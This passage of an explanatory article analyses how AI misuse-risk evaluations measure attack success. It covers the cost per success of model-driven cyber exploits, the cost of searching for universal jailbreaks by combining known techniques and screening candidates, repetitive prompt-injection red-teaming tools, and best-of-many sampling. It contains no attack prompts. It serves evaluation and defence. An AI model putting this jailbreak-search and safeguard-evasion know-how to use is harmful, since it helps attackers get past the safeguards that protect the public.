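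If the safety limit is a 1% chance of success, the model passes when the evaluator counts one attacker and fails when the evaluator counts a thousand together. Both calculations are correct. It matters little which attacker gets instructions that could help somebody kill many people, so for that risk the evaluator should count all the attackers together. A company that wants to know whether a particular criminal could break into its email assistant should count only that criminal's attempts.

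The pooled count should include only queries of the kind the test measured. If a service gets 10 million queries a day and only 1,000 are attacks, applying the success rate measured on attacks to all 10 million would overstate the expected number of harmful responses 10,000-fold.

For minor harms across a large service, the expected number of failures is more informative than the chance of at least one. Ten million queries lead to about ten failures at a failure rate of one in a million, and about a hundred at one in 100,000. The chance of at least one failure is above 99.99% in both cases.

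The experiments by Jones and colleagues could describe one attacker with a script or 100,000 people who each ask once. The formulas give the same result for both because the queries are independent and nobody learns from a response. Real attackers learn, and a group can share a query that works. If the worst query has an elicitation probability of 1.3%, anyone who knows that query and sends it 100 times has a 73% chance of at least one success.

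A threshold therefore has to specify which of the three measures applies, whose queries count, how many queries there are and over what period. "Less than 1% risk" could refer to any row of the table, but an evaluator can test a limit such as "less than a 1% chance that any of 1,000 attackers, with 1,000 queries each, gets a correct answer this year".

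## Cyber capability tests and the cost of one success

Money often limits how many attempts someone can make. A person who pays for a model by the token can keep trying until the budget runs out, so the cost of one success can be more useful to know than the success rate of a single attempt. This matters most in cyber capability tests, where the attacker uses the model as a tool rather than attacking it. The evaluator gives the model a test system to break into or a flawed program to exploit. An attempt is one run of the model, which ends when it reaches the goal or hits a limit on steps, tokens or time.

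Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* (December 2025) proposes reporting an "expected cost per success" for each challenge alongside its success rate. Irregular sells cyber capability tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes it as a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, and Irregular says several leading laboratories use its evaluation platform. The company has an interest in persuading people that low success rates deserve careful measurement, because that takes more runs, but anyone can check its arithmetic.

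### From success rate to cost

Suppose every run on a challenge succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The first success comes on run n if the n − 1 runs before it all fail, which has probability

(1 − p)^(n−1) × p

This is the geometric distribution. To find its mean m, consider the first run. It always adds one to the count, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the attacker back at the start, with another m runs to expect. So

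m = 1 + (1 − p) × m

m = 1/p

If the average run costs c dollars, the expected cost of the first success is c/p. An evaluator estimates this by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes, which is how Irregular defines the measure. Its two worked results come from tests of a leading model of the time:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
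|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a published flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The formula reproduces both figures. $3.81/0.017 is $224, and $40.18/0.0416 is just under $966, which Irregular seems to have rounded down. A success on the cryptographic challenge costs less than a quarter as much as one on the other challenge, even though its lower success rate makes it look harder. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost of a success is manageable.

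The average cost c has to include the failed runs. Only someone who knew in advance which run would work could pay just $2.87. The two "costs of success" are easy to confuse, but they differ by a factor of 78 in the first row and 135 in the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Irregular put "API costs per successful solution" at about a third of those for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal token prices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that successful runs were substantially less expensive. OpenAI's phrase could mean either quantity, while Irregular's seems to mean only the cost of the runs that worked. Neither company gives a dollar amount.

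### What an average leaves out

An attacker who budgets for exactly the average number of runs may well end up with nothing. When p is small, 1/p runs give only the familiar 63% chance of at least one success. To reach 95%, the attacker needs enough runs that (1 − p)^k falls to 5%. That gives k = log(0.05)/log(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. For Irregular's two challenges, the budgets are:

| Chance of at least one success | Cryptographic challenge | Network challenge |
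|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 runs, $156 | 17 runs, $683 |
| About 63% | 59 runs, $224 | 24 runs, $965 |
| 95% | 175 runs, $667 | 71 runs, $2,853 |

None of these amounts would stop a moderately funded criminal, so Irregular's conclusion still holds. The difference matters more when costs are near a threshold. If an evaluator considers a capability worrying once it costs less than $500, the cryptographic challenge meets that threshold on its average cost but not on the cost of a 95% chance of success.

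The geometric distribution is also memoryless, so if p is 1.7%, an attacker who has spent $224 without success should expect to spend another $224. In practice, nobody knows p for a new target, and a long run of failures suggests that the target is harder than the test challenge.

#### How uncertain the cost is

Estimates of the cost per success are very imprecise when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't say how many runs lie behind its two results, so this example uses an invented test with one success in 60 runs at $3.81 each. The estimated cost per success is $229. But the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.042% to 8.9%, and dividing $3.81 by those rates gives a cost per success from about $43 to about $9,000. A small-time criminal could easily pay $43, but $9,000 might deter them. Ten successes in 600 runs would give the same estimate with a range of about $125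 to $475, and the test would cost about $2,300.

If no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero, but an evaluator can still give a lower limit on the cost per success. Zero successes in a large number n of similar runs puts p below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the cost per success is probably more than a third of what the evaluator spent. Irregular makes the same point informally when it contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that someone abandoned after $2. The $2 attempt gives almost no information about the cost per success, while the $10,000 result suggests that it is above about $3,300.

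Irregular also treats zero successes as a likely capability threshold, and any nonzero rate as a matter of economics. This is hard to reconcile with its own argument that a model may have a capability and express it only occasionally. A model with a 1% success rate has a 55% chance of failing 60 times in a row. At $3.81 a run, the challenge would be about equally likely to appear as "never solved" or as "solved for $229 or less".

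#### Averages over different targets

Irregular rightly calculates its measure for one challenge at a time. Fresh runs of a model on an identical challenge come close to the independent attempts with a fixed p that the derivation requires. Pooling several challenges brings back the problem of heterogeneity. Suppose a run costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time on one system and 0.1% on another. An evaluator who runs the model equally often on both will report about $20 per success, but breaking in costs an average of $10 for the first system and $1,000 for the second. The $20 figure is correct only for someone who splits the runs equally and doesn't care which system is broken into.

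### How long a run should last

The cost of a success also depends on when the evaluator stops a failing run. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, and failed runs must have averaged about $41.60, because they continued to a limit of 1,000 steps. If every successful run finished before costing more than $10, an attacker who stopped all runs at that point would have kept every success and paid at most $10/0.0416, or $240, for each one, which is a quarter of the published figure.

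Stopping a run too early can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per run in AISI's tests. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit still cost only about $10. Older models gained less from the extra budget, so a limit that was high enough for them can be too low for a newer model.

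AISI found that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the limit on each run increases. The cost is high at very low limits because almost no runs succeed, and it rises again when the limit is very high because most of the money goes to runs that went wrong long ago. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success as long as the next dollar spent on unfinished runs is more likely to produce a success than the average dollar spent so far.

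The token limit with the highest success rate can therefore be far from the one that needs the fewest tokens per success. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole allowance, a success would take on average 40 million tokens at the low limit and 167 million at the high one. Successful runs stop early, so the real gap would be smaller. An attacker who can restart freely might prefer many short runs, even though the long ones look much more dangerous in a table of success rates.

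AISI recommends calculating the cost at several limits and looking for the lowest. This is good advice when there are many successes. With only one or two, the cheapest limit is just where those runs happened to finish, and an evaluator who reports that cost will understate the attack's cost. A new set of runs at the chosen limit would correct this. AISI says its samples are too small for precise success rates.

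### When cost is the right measure

Expected cost per success suits a criminal who attacks many targets. Irregular has in mind attackers with limited resources who can choose among many systems, retry with little risk and do well enough if a few attempts work. Over many attempts, they pay close to the expected cost for each success. If 10,000 systems were all as vulnerable as the cryptographic challenge, one run against each would cost $38,100 and produce about 170 successes. The cost per success would rarely fall outside the range from $195 to $265. The 95% budget matters more to an attacker who needs a single success.

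The attacker must also be able to recognise a success cheaply, which is usually easy in cyber attacks. Where it isn't, checking can cost far more than running the model. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model reports success in 30% of its runs on the cryptographic challenge and an expert charges $20 to check each report. Checking then adds an average of $6 per run and raises the cost per real success from $224 to $577.

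The cost of one success is a poor measure when the attacker wants one particular, well-defended target. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, close off the route or have legal and political consequences. If the attacker gets only three tries at a 1.7% success rate, the chance of success is 5%, and spending more doesn't raise it. Irregular accepts this and says that for such operations a high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

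Irregular lists other limits of its measure. A skilled group may build better tools and pay less than the evaluator did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluator's setup will pay more. Real systems have monitoring and active defences that test environments often lack, and these affect both the success rate and the cost. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or publishing token counts next to the dollar figures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, announced models that were better and cheaper per token than the versions they replaced.

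Most of these figures also leave out the cost of getting past a model's safeguards. Laboratories usually switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, but a criminal using the public version has to get past them. When Anthropic ran one exploitation test 410 times on Fable 5 with its safeguards on, they flagged 407 of the runs. The $224 is therefore closer to the cost for someone with an unprotected model, and others would have to add the cost of finding a jailbreak.

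### What the laboratories report

Irregular complained in 2025 that system cards mostly gave success rates and hardly any costs. The 2026 cards include more about tokens and time, but their main results are still success rates, and the type of rate varies between tests.

| Test | Runs per challenge | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (Anthropic) | 1 | Share of challenges solved in one run |
| Firefox 147 (Anthropic) | 5 | Share of all runs that succeeded |
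| ExploitBench (Anthropic) | 3 or 5, depending on the model, in each of two modes | Average progress per run, and combined progress over three runs |
| ExploitBench (OpenAI) | 5 | Combined progress over five runs |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| Cyber ranges (UK AISI, for Anthropic) | 10 | Number of runs that completed the attack |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular, for OpenAI) | Not given | Average success rate, and share solved at least once |

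#### Anthropic: mostly single runs

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which a model is given known crashes in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories. Each run starts from one category, and the model has to turn a crash into a working exploit. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other protections, so success doesn't amount to taking over a real user's browser. With five runs per category, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 runs (88.4%), and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

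The 8.8% must be 22 of the 250 runs, although Anthropic at one point calls it a share of "targets". It can't be a share of the 50 categories, because 8.8% of 50 is 4.4, which is not a whole number.

If runs are independent, Opus 4.8's 8.8% success rate per run gives it a 1 − 0.912^10, or 60%, chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 99% chance in 50. Mythos 5 reaches 98.7% in two runs. The gap between the models is therefore large for an attacker with one run, moderate for one with ten and negligible for one with 50. The difference remains clear at any budget in the expected number of runs per exploit, which is about 11 for Opus 4.8 and 1.1 for Mythos 5.

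The runs may well differ in difficulty. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of results from the earlier Mythos Preview card, also lists a version of the test with the top two bugs removed, which suggests that a few bugs were unusually useful. If Opus 4.8's successes all came from the same four or five categories, an attacker limited to one random category would have only about a 9% chance of success, however many runs they made. The 60% still holds for an attacker who picks a category at random before each run, as in the earlier ten-task example.

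Opus 4.8 is also the model that takes over when Fable 5's safeguards flag a request. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The comparison seems fair, but Opus 4.8 would probably write a working exploit within a dozen tries if its own restrictions were removed.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved full control on more than half of the flaws. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 achieved full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. The June figure is a share of flaws and the September figure is a share of runs, so the newer model could have improved a great deal even though the two results sound the same.

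The test from the UK AI Security Institute has the most runs per challenge. Its "ranges" are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In results that Anthropic quotes, Mythos 5 completed one range in six of ten attempts. It failed all ten attempts on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed three times. Publishing the counts lets readers calculate the quantity they need. But ten runs leave much uncertainty, since a model with a 15% success rate would fail all ten about one time in five.

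#### OpenAI: more credit for the best of several runs

OpenAI scores ExploitBench over five attempts at each flaw, giving the model full credit if any attempt achieves full control. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Anthropic calculates a measure with nearly the same name over three runs, so the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable. A model that fully exploits a flaw in 30% of runs has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts and an 83% chance in five. The benchmark's public leaderboard, as Anthropic describes it, also uses three trials and lists each model's spending. OpenAI warns that Astra's score may also be too high because the model might have seen some of these old flaws in training.

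SRE-Bench has 262 tasks in which a model must work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI ran each task four times. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had the same chance of success on every task, it should have reached 96% within four attempts. It must have had close to no chance on many of the tasks, so an attacker who needed one of those solved would gain little from a few more runs. OpenAI also totals the tokens from all four attempts, and Astra used about a quarter as many as Sol. This is most of what a reader would need to calculate a cost.

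In tests for OpenAI on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Irregular reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on average and at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once in six of the ten, and its average was 27%. Irregular doesn't publish the number of runs, which readers need to interpret "at least once". Succeeding at least once in nine scenarios would be more alarming if each had been run three times than if each had been run a hundred times.

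### Which results decided anything

None of these cards compares a cyber success rate with a numerical limit. OpenAI does so for several biology tests, using an "indicative threshold" such as the score of an 80th-percentile expert. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their cyber thresholds in words.

Anthropic has two tiers of cyber capability. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts operations entirely on its own and develops new offensive capabilities. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1; the model had scored 88.4% in the Firefox test. Mythos 5.1 reached 98.0% in September, and Anthropic said it was "getting closer to Tier 2" but kept it in Tier 1 because it had not yet seen novel offensive capability. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on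 every cyber test. It again saw no novel offensive capability, but it temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks because of the model's capabilities.

The Firefox test starts from known crashes, so no score on it could show that a model invents new kinds of attack. Converting 8.8% to 60% wouldn't have changed a tier either. The test results did influence the decision about safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 performed strongly enough to justify extra safeguards despite its tier, but doesn't say which result, or what rate, would have been low enough to do without them.

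OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had reached its highest level, Critical. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it. A model can qualify as Critical in either of two ways, one of which is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The word "can" means that this criterion depends mostly on whether the model succeeds at all, so pass@k, or even a single well-documented success, is more relevant evidence than the average run.

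The most direct evidence came from a test in which OpenAI's experts watched Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel but gave it no ideas. OpenAI reports that the model broke the browser in 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but its targets may have been different and its tests gave the model fewer resources. Irregular tested without internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional copies of the model that work on parts of the task.

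With 64 subagents, one "attempt" can contain hundreds of smaller ones, so a per-attempt success rate would depend heavily on what OpenAI chose to count as an attempt. The cost of the whole campaign wouldn't depend on that choice, but OpenAI gives only the hours.

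## Searching many candidate attacks and keeping the best

An attacker who fails with one attack can try another, and an attack that works well can be reused, so most of the cost is in the search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that cost for four leading models in July 2026. The estimated cost of finding one reusable attack was about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no such attack for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated the cost for these models at more than $14,200.

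### One jailbreak for many requests

A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, while an ordinary one may work on only one. This matters because a project such as building a weapon raises many questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information out of a model. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of 72 requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

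An attempt here is one candidate jailbreak applied to one request. The attacker wants to find a good candidate, and testing each one takes many attempts.

The researchers built their candidate attacks from 67 known techniques, which give more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) had picked. They first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on half of the new requests went on to all 72.

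| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Random search found a universal jailbreak about once in 16 candidates for Grok and once in 56 for Gemini. If the red-teamer chose the candidates, one or two would usually be enough for Grok, and two or three for Gemini. The published prices are for random search, so an experienced attacker would probably pay less. However, those prices don't include what the attacker already spent on earlier searches to gain that experience.

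Repeating requests without a jailbreak worked much less well. When the researchers sent each of their 360 requests ten times this way, Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none.

### What a search costs

Timm and colleagues estimate a price from these counts by modeling an attacker who tries candidates in random order. The attacker first tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. Otherwise, the attacker runs a longer test of 103 requests, enough to distinguish fairly reliably between an 85% success rate and a 75% one. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes the longer test.

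The screen rarely rejects a good candidate. One that works on 80% of requests passes 99% of the time. But a candidate that works on only 20% still passes 5.6% of the time, so about 56 out of 1,000 such candidates would pass by luck. The longer test filters them out. An evaluator who skipped the longer test and reported the best screening results would greatly overstate how effective those candidates are.

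The estimated price is a product of four factors:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates searched × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs two cents, that 10% of candidates survive the screen, and that 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and the survivors get another 95 to bring them up to 103. The average is

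8 + 0.10 × (103 − 8) = 17.5 attempts per candidate

The attacker has to go through about 1,000/20 = 50 candidates to find one that passes. (This example counts 20 passing candidates, whereas the paper adds up each candidate's estimated chance of passing both tests.) Before the last factor, the search costs $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 = $17.50. Without a screen, it would cost $0.02 × 103 × 50 = $103. Screening made a similar difference in the leaderboard's estimates, cutting the median price over the five domains from $925 to $164 for Grok and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini.

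#### The correction for near-duplicates

Twenty successful candidates may be twenty versions of one idea. Timm and colleagues measure how similar two candidates are by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, after leaving out any that every candidate uses. If m candidates are equally successful and every pair has similarity ρ, the correction works out as

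1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For 20 successes with a similarity of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so the 20 count as about seven distinct successes and the price in the example rises from $17.50 to about $51.

This factor probably makes the price too high for the attacker in the model, who tries candidates in random order. The argument for the factor is that successful attacks are harder to find when they are similar than when they are varied. But if 20 of 1,000 shuffled candidates work, the attacker finds the first after about 50 tries on average, whether the 20 share one idea or use 20 different ones. Similarity would matter to an attacker who explores one idea at a time, or to a developer who hopes to block all 20 with one fix.

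Other choices also affect the dollar figures. In the researchers' checks, the price fell when they raised the standard for a universal jailbreak, because confirming that a candidate meets a standard near 100% takes fewer requests. The lower price probably doesn't mean that better jailbreaks are cheaper to find. The prices also cover only the tested model's tokens and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without those tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but aren't absolute prices. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all their checks.

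#### A price for a jailbreak nobody found

If no candidate passes, the formula divides by zero, as the cost per success does when no run succeeds. Timm and colleagues then replace the number of successes with three, which amounts to the same 3/n limit. For 1,000 random candidates, the limit is 0.3%, so an attacker would have to search at least 333 candidates on average. They report the result as ">$14.2k" and interpret it as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

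This interpretation is too strong, because the calculation sets a minimum only for the average cost, and a lucky attacker can pay less. If the true success rate were 0.3%, 63% of attackers would succeed within 333 candidates and so pay no more than the supposed minimum. About one in twenty would succeed within 17 candidates, for roughly $725.

The $14,200 figure also looks wrong. It is the same for every model without a universal jailbreak, although their token prices differ. It is also the same whether the attacker screens candidates or gives every candidate all 103 tests. According to the formula, those two costs can be equal only if practically every candidate passes the screen. If $14,200 is right without screening, and if hardly any candidates pass, an attacker who screens would pay about 8/103 as much, or $1,100.

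*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public summary, describes the spread between models as "over a hundredfold". In the chemical domain, Grok's price is $102, so the gap is 139-fold using the published minimum but only about 11-fold using $1,100. The real gap could be far larger than either, because random search might never succeed against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts of 63, 18, 0 and 0 are better evidence of the difference between models than the dollar figures.

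Even a correct minimum would apply only to this kind of search. A rate of 0.3% among 100 million combinations would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks, so many could exist even if a search of 1,000 found none. The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues expect to work better against the most robust models but to cost more. Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute has tested models from most of the leading laboratories, reported around the release of GPT-5 that jailbreaks had succeeded against every frontier model, although safety improvements had made them much harder. Those models were older, but the result is a reason for caution about the two zeros.

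### How many different attacks is 10,000 attempts?

Although the correction for near-duplicates is doubtful as part of a price, the same arithmetic is useful for judging how much a test has shown. Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts by rewording each of 20 ideas 500 times, and none succeeds. If two versions of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, with correlation r, the attempts carry about as much information as

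10,000 / (1 + 499 × r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of attempts.

| Correlation within an idea | Effective number of attempts | Highest success rate still plausible after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 385 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 66 | 4.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

The last column uses 95% confidence and is approximate. Even a small correlation removes most of the apparent precision. The red team would learn much more from a few hundred new ideas than from another 10,000 rewordings.

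Some evidence suggests that automated red teams repeat themselves like this. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two tools that learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Against a small Qwen model, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one version of the model to resist each collection and tested both versions against three new attacks. Under the attack that worked best against it, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

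This is probably because once a tool finds a trick that works, it earns more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both tools include features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He et al. had a language model sort the injections by underlying technique and rate how well the techniques found so far could explain attacks from outside the collection. For both tools, this score stopped improving early in the run, while the number of successful injections kept growing.

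*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports the result under a headline that ends "thousands of times". The headline fairly describes what probably happened, but the evidence on defences is thin. As Zorz points out, 47.5% and 27.5% are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already broken them. In the other three comparisons, the two versions differed by only one or two tasks, and in one the larger collection gave the better defence. The early plateau is stronger evidence of repetition than the difference in defences.

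How much to discount repeated attempts depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If real attackers will use the same tool, its rewordings are a fair sample of what they will send, so each one counts as a full attempt. If the evaluator wants to know whether some other attack would work, the number of different ideas tried matters much more than the number of rewordings.

### Choosing among outputs

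An attacker can also collect many answers to one request and use only the best. This helps only if the attacker can recognise a good answer. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, but testing a laboratory protocol means carrying it out, which may take months.

The leaderboard scores these cases the same way. The people who checked its automatic judges weren't subject experts, and they assessed whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to evaluate, not whether it was correct. Grok's price is lower for chemistry ($102) than for cyber ($206), but an attacker who wants chemistry answers still has to find out which ones are right. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that capable models lose little accuracy when jailbroken. That would reduce the problem, but not for questions the model gets wrong even without a jailbreak.

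Suppose 1% of a model's answers are correct, and the attacker has a checker that accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are correct, and the checker accepts them all. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong answers. Only 100 of the 595 accepted answers, or 16.8%, are correct.

Producing more answers makes it more likely that the checker accepts something, but it doesn't improve that 16.8%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for someone who acts on one accepted answer chosen at random. If p is the share of correct answers, t the share of correct answers the checker accepts and f the share of wrong ones it accepts, then the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N tries is

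(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer.

| Answers produced | At least one is correct (pass@N) | The attacker picks a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 16.8% |

So pass@1,000 overstates this attacker's chance of success by a factor of six. The checker still raises that chance from 1% to almost 17%. To reach 90%, the checker could wrongly accept no more than about one in 900 wrong answers. A better model would also help. If 20% of its answers were correct, the same 5% checker error would allow a success rate of 83%.

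The limit also assumes that the attacker can act only once. Someone who can try six accepted answers has about a 67% chance that at least one is correct. Six trials are easy if each means running a script for a second, and pass@N is then close to the right measure, but they may not be feasible if each means carrying out a protocol that takes months.

#### When more tries make things worse

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already described this limit for programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models retry until a program passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. Many weaker models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of the programs that passed the basic tests were wrong. A perfect checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, would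 remove the limit.

They also accounted for the harm from wrong answers. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined. Further tries made the result worse because easy problems produced correct answers early, and later acceptances came mostly from hard problems, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. In some cases it was best not to try at all. This would be true for the attacker in the example above if the loss from acting on a wrong answer were more than about a fifth of the gain from a correct one.

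These papers use the term "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted answers that are wrong (83% in the example), while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts (5%).

#### Asking for a second opinion

Checking each answer twice helps if the two checkers make independent mistakes. Both would then accept only 0.25% of wrong answers, and 80% of the answers that passed both would be correct. If both checkers accepted the same wrong answers, only 16.8% of the accepted answers would be correct, as with one checker.

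Iyengar's data show that real checkers can share many of their mistakes. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of a single judgment changed the final success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised the rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of answers. Checking a dangerous protocol is probably more like checking answers to science questions than to mathematics problems, so an attacker might gain something from extra checks, but far less than if the mistakes were independent.

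### Best-of-many and one-shot rates

Keeping the best result also distorts comparisons between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. For the first method, the original researchers generated 392 answers per request, eight at each of 49 model settings, and used a scoring model to pick the best. For the second, they refined the attack over 500 steps but drew only one answer from the final version.

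Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these percentages measure different things. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the winning method might have won mostly because it had more tries. They suggest a fairer test would also have given the other method 392 tries, using the versions of the attack it produced along the way.

They then tested the effect of repetition alone on an older model, Llama 2 7B. An earlier study had found that the model complied with 31% of 160 plain requests when asked once, and that the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88% with about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a very high temperature and got at least one success on 83%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't exactly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage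 disappears when the plain requests are also repeated. Many of the requests were also fairly harmless (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which makes 83% a poor measure of danger. FAR.AI's much lower results from ten plain repetitions show that the finding doesn't carry over to current models and more clearly harmful requests.

The experiments also bear on whether an attacker can recognise success. Picking answers with the scoring model worked almost as well as picking them with the judge that decided the final result. But the scoring model and the judge had the same kind of training on similar data, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. An attacker who needs correct answers would need a way of picking them that is more accurate than the judge.

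A one-attempt success rate can also depend on an earlier search. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards "within one attempt", which for Gemini 4 Neon is 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so many people had already searched for good ones before the attempt was measured. The average also doesn't describe the risk from someone who has a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on at least three-quarters of the requests in a domain. That risk depends on the success rate of the one attack they kept, while the effort of searching matters for people who haven't found one yet.

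## Attacks that must work every time

Someone who saves a jailbreak to reuse or sell needs it to keep working. Published success rates are a poor guide to whether it will, because researchers usually count a jailbreak after one success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, point out in *The Great Pretender* that an attack method with a reported 80% success rate can still produce a prompt that works in only five of ten attempts. They propose counting a jailbreak only if the judge finds it successful k times in a row.

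### Searching for an attack and testing it again

The experiment has three settings that are easy to confuse. The first is the search budget, which lets the random-variation attack try up to 10,000 candidates per request. The second is the acceptance threshold. A candidate must succeed 1, 5 or 10 times in a row, with a fresh answer from the target model each time, before the search stops and keeps it. The third is the re-test threshold, which requires the kept attack to get 1, 5 or 10 harmful verdicts in a row.

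Monteuuis and colleagues call the acceptance threshold a "generation budget", but raising it makes the search more selective rather than giving the attacker more candidates.

The experiments covered four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One attack used random variations, two (PAIR and TAP) used a second model to rewrite the request, and one (Crescendo) worked towards the request over a conversation. Two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard served as judges.

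| Change | Effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Re-test threshold from 1 to 10 verdicts | Falls by 12 to 24 points |
| Acceptance threshold from 1 to 10 successes | Rises by 12 to 30 points, with a ten-verdict re-test |
| Judge's temperature during the search | Shifts by 20 to 30 points, for random variations with the larger judge |
| Judge's temperature during the re-test, from 0 to 1 | Falls by 15 to 54 points |

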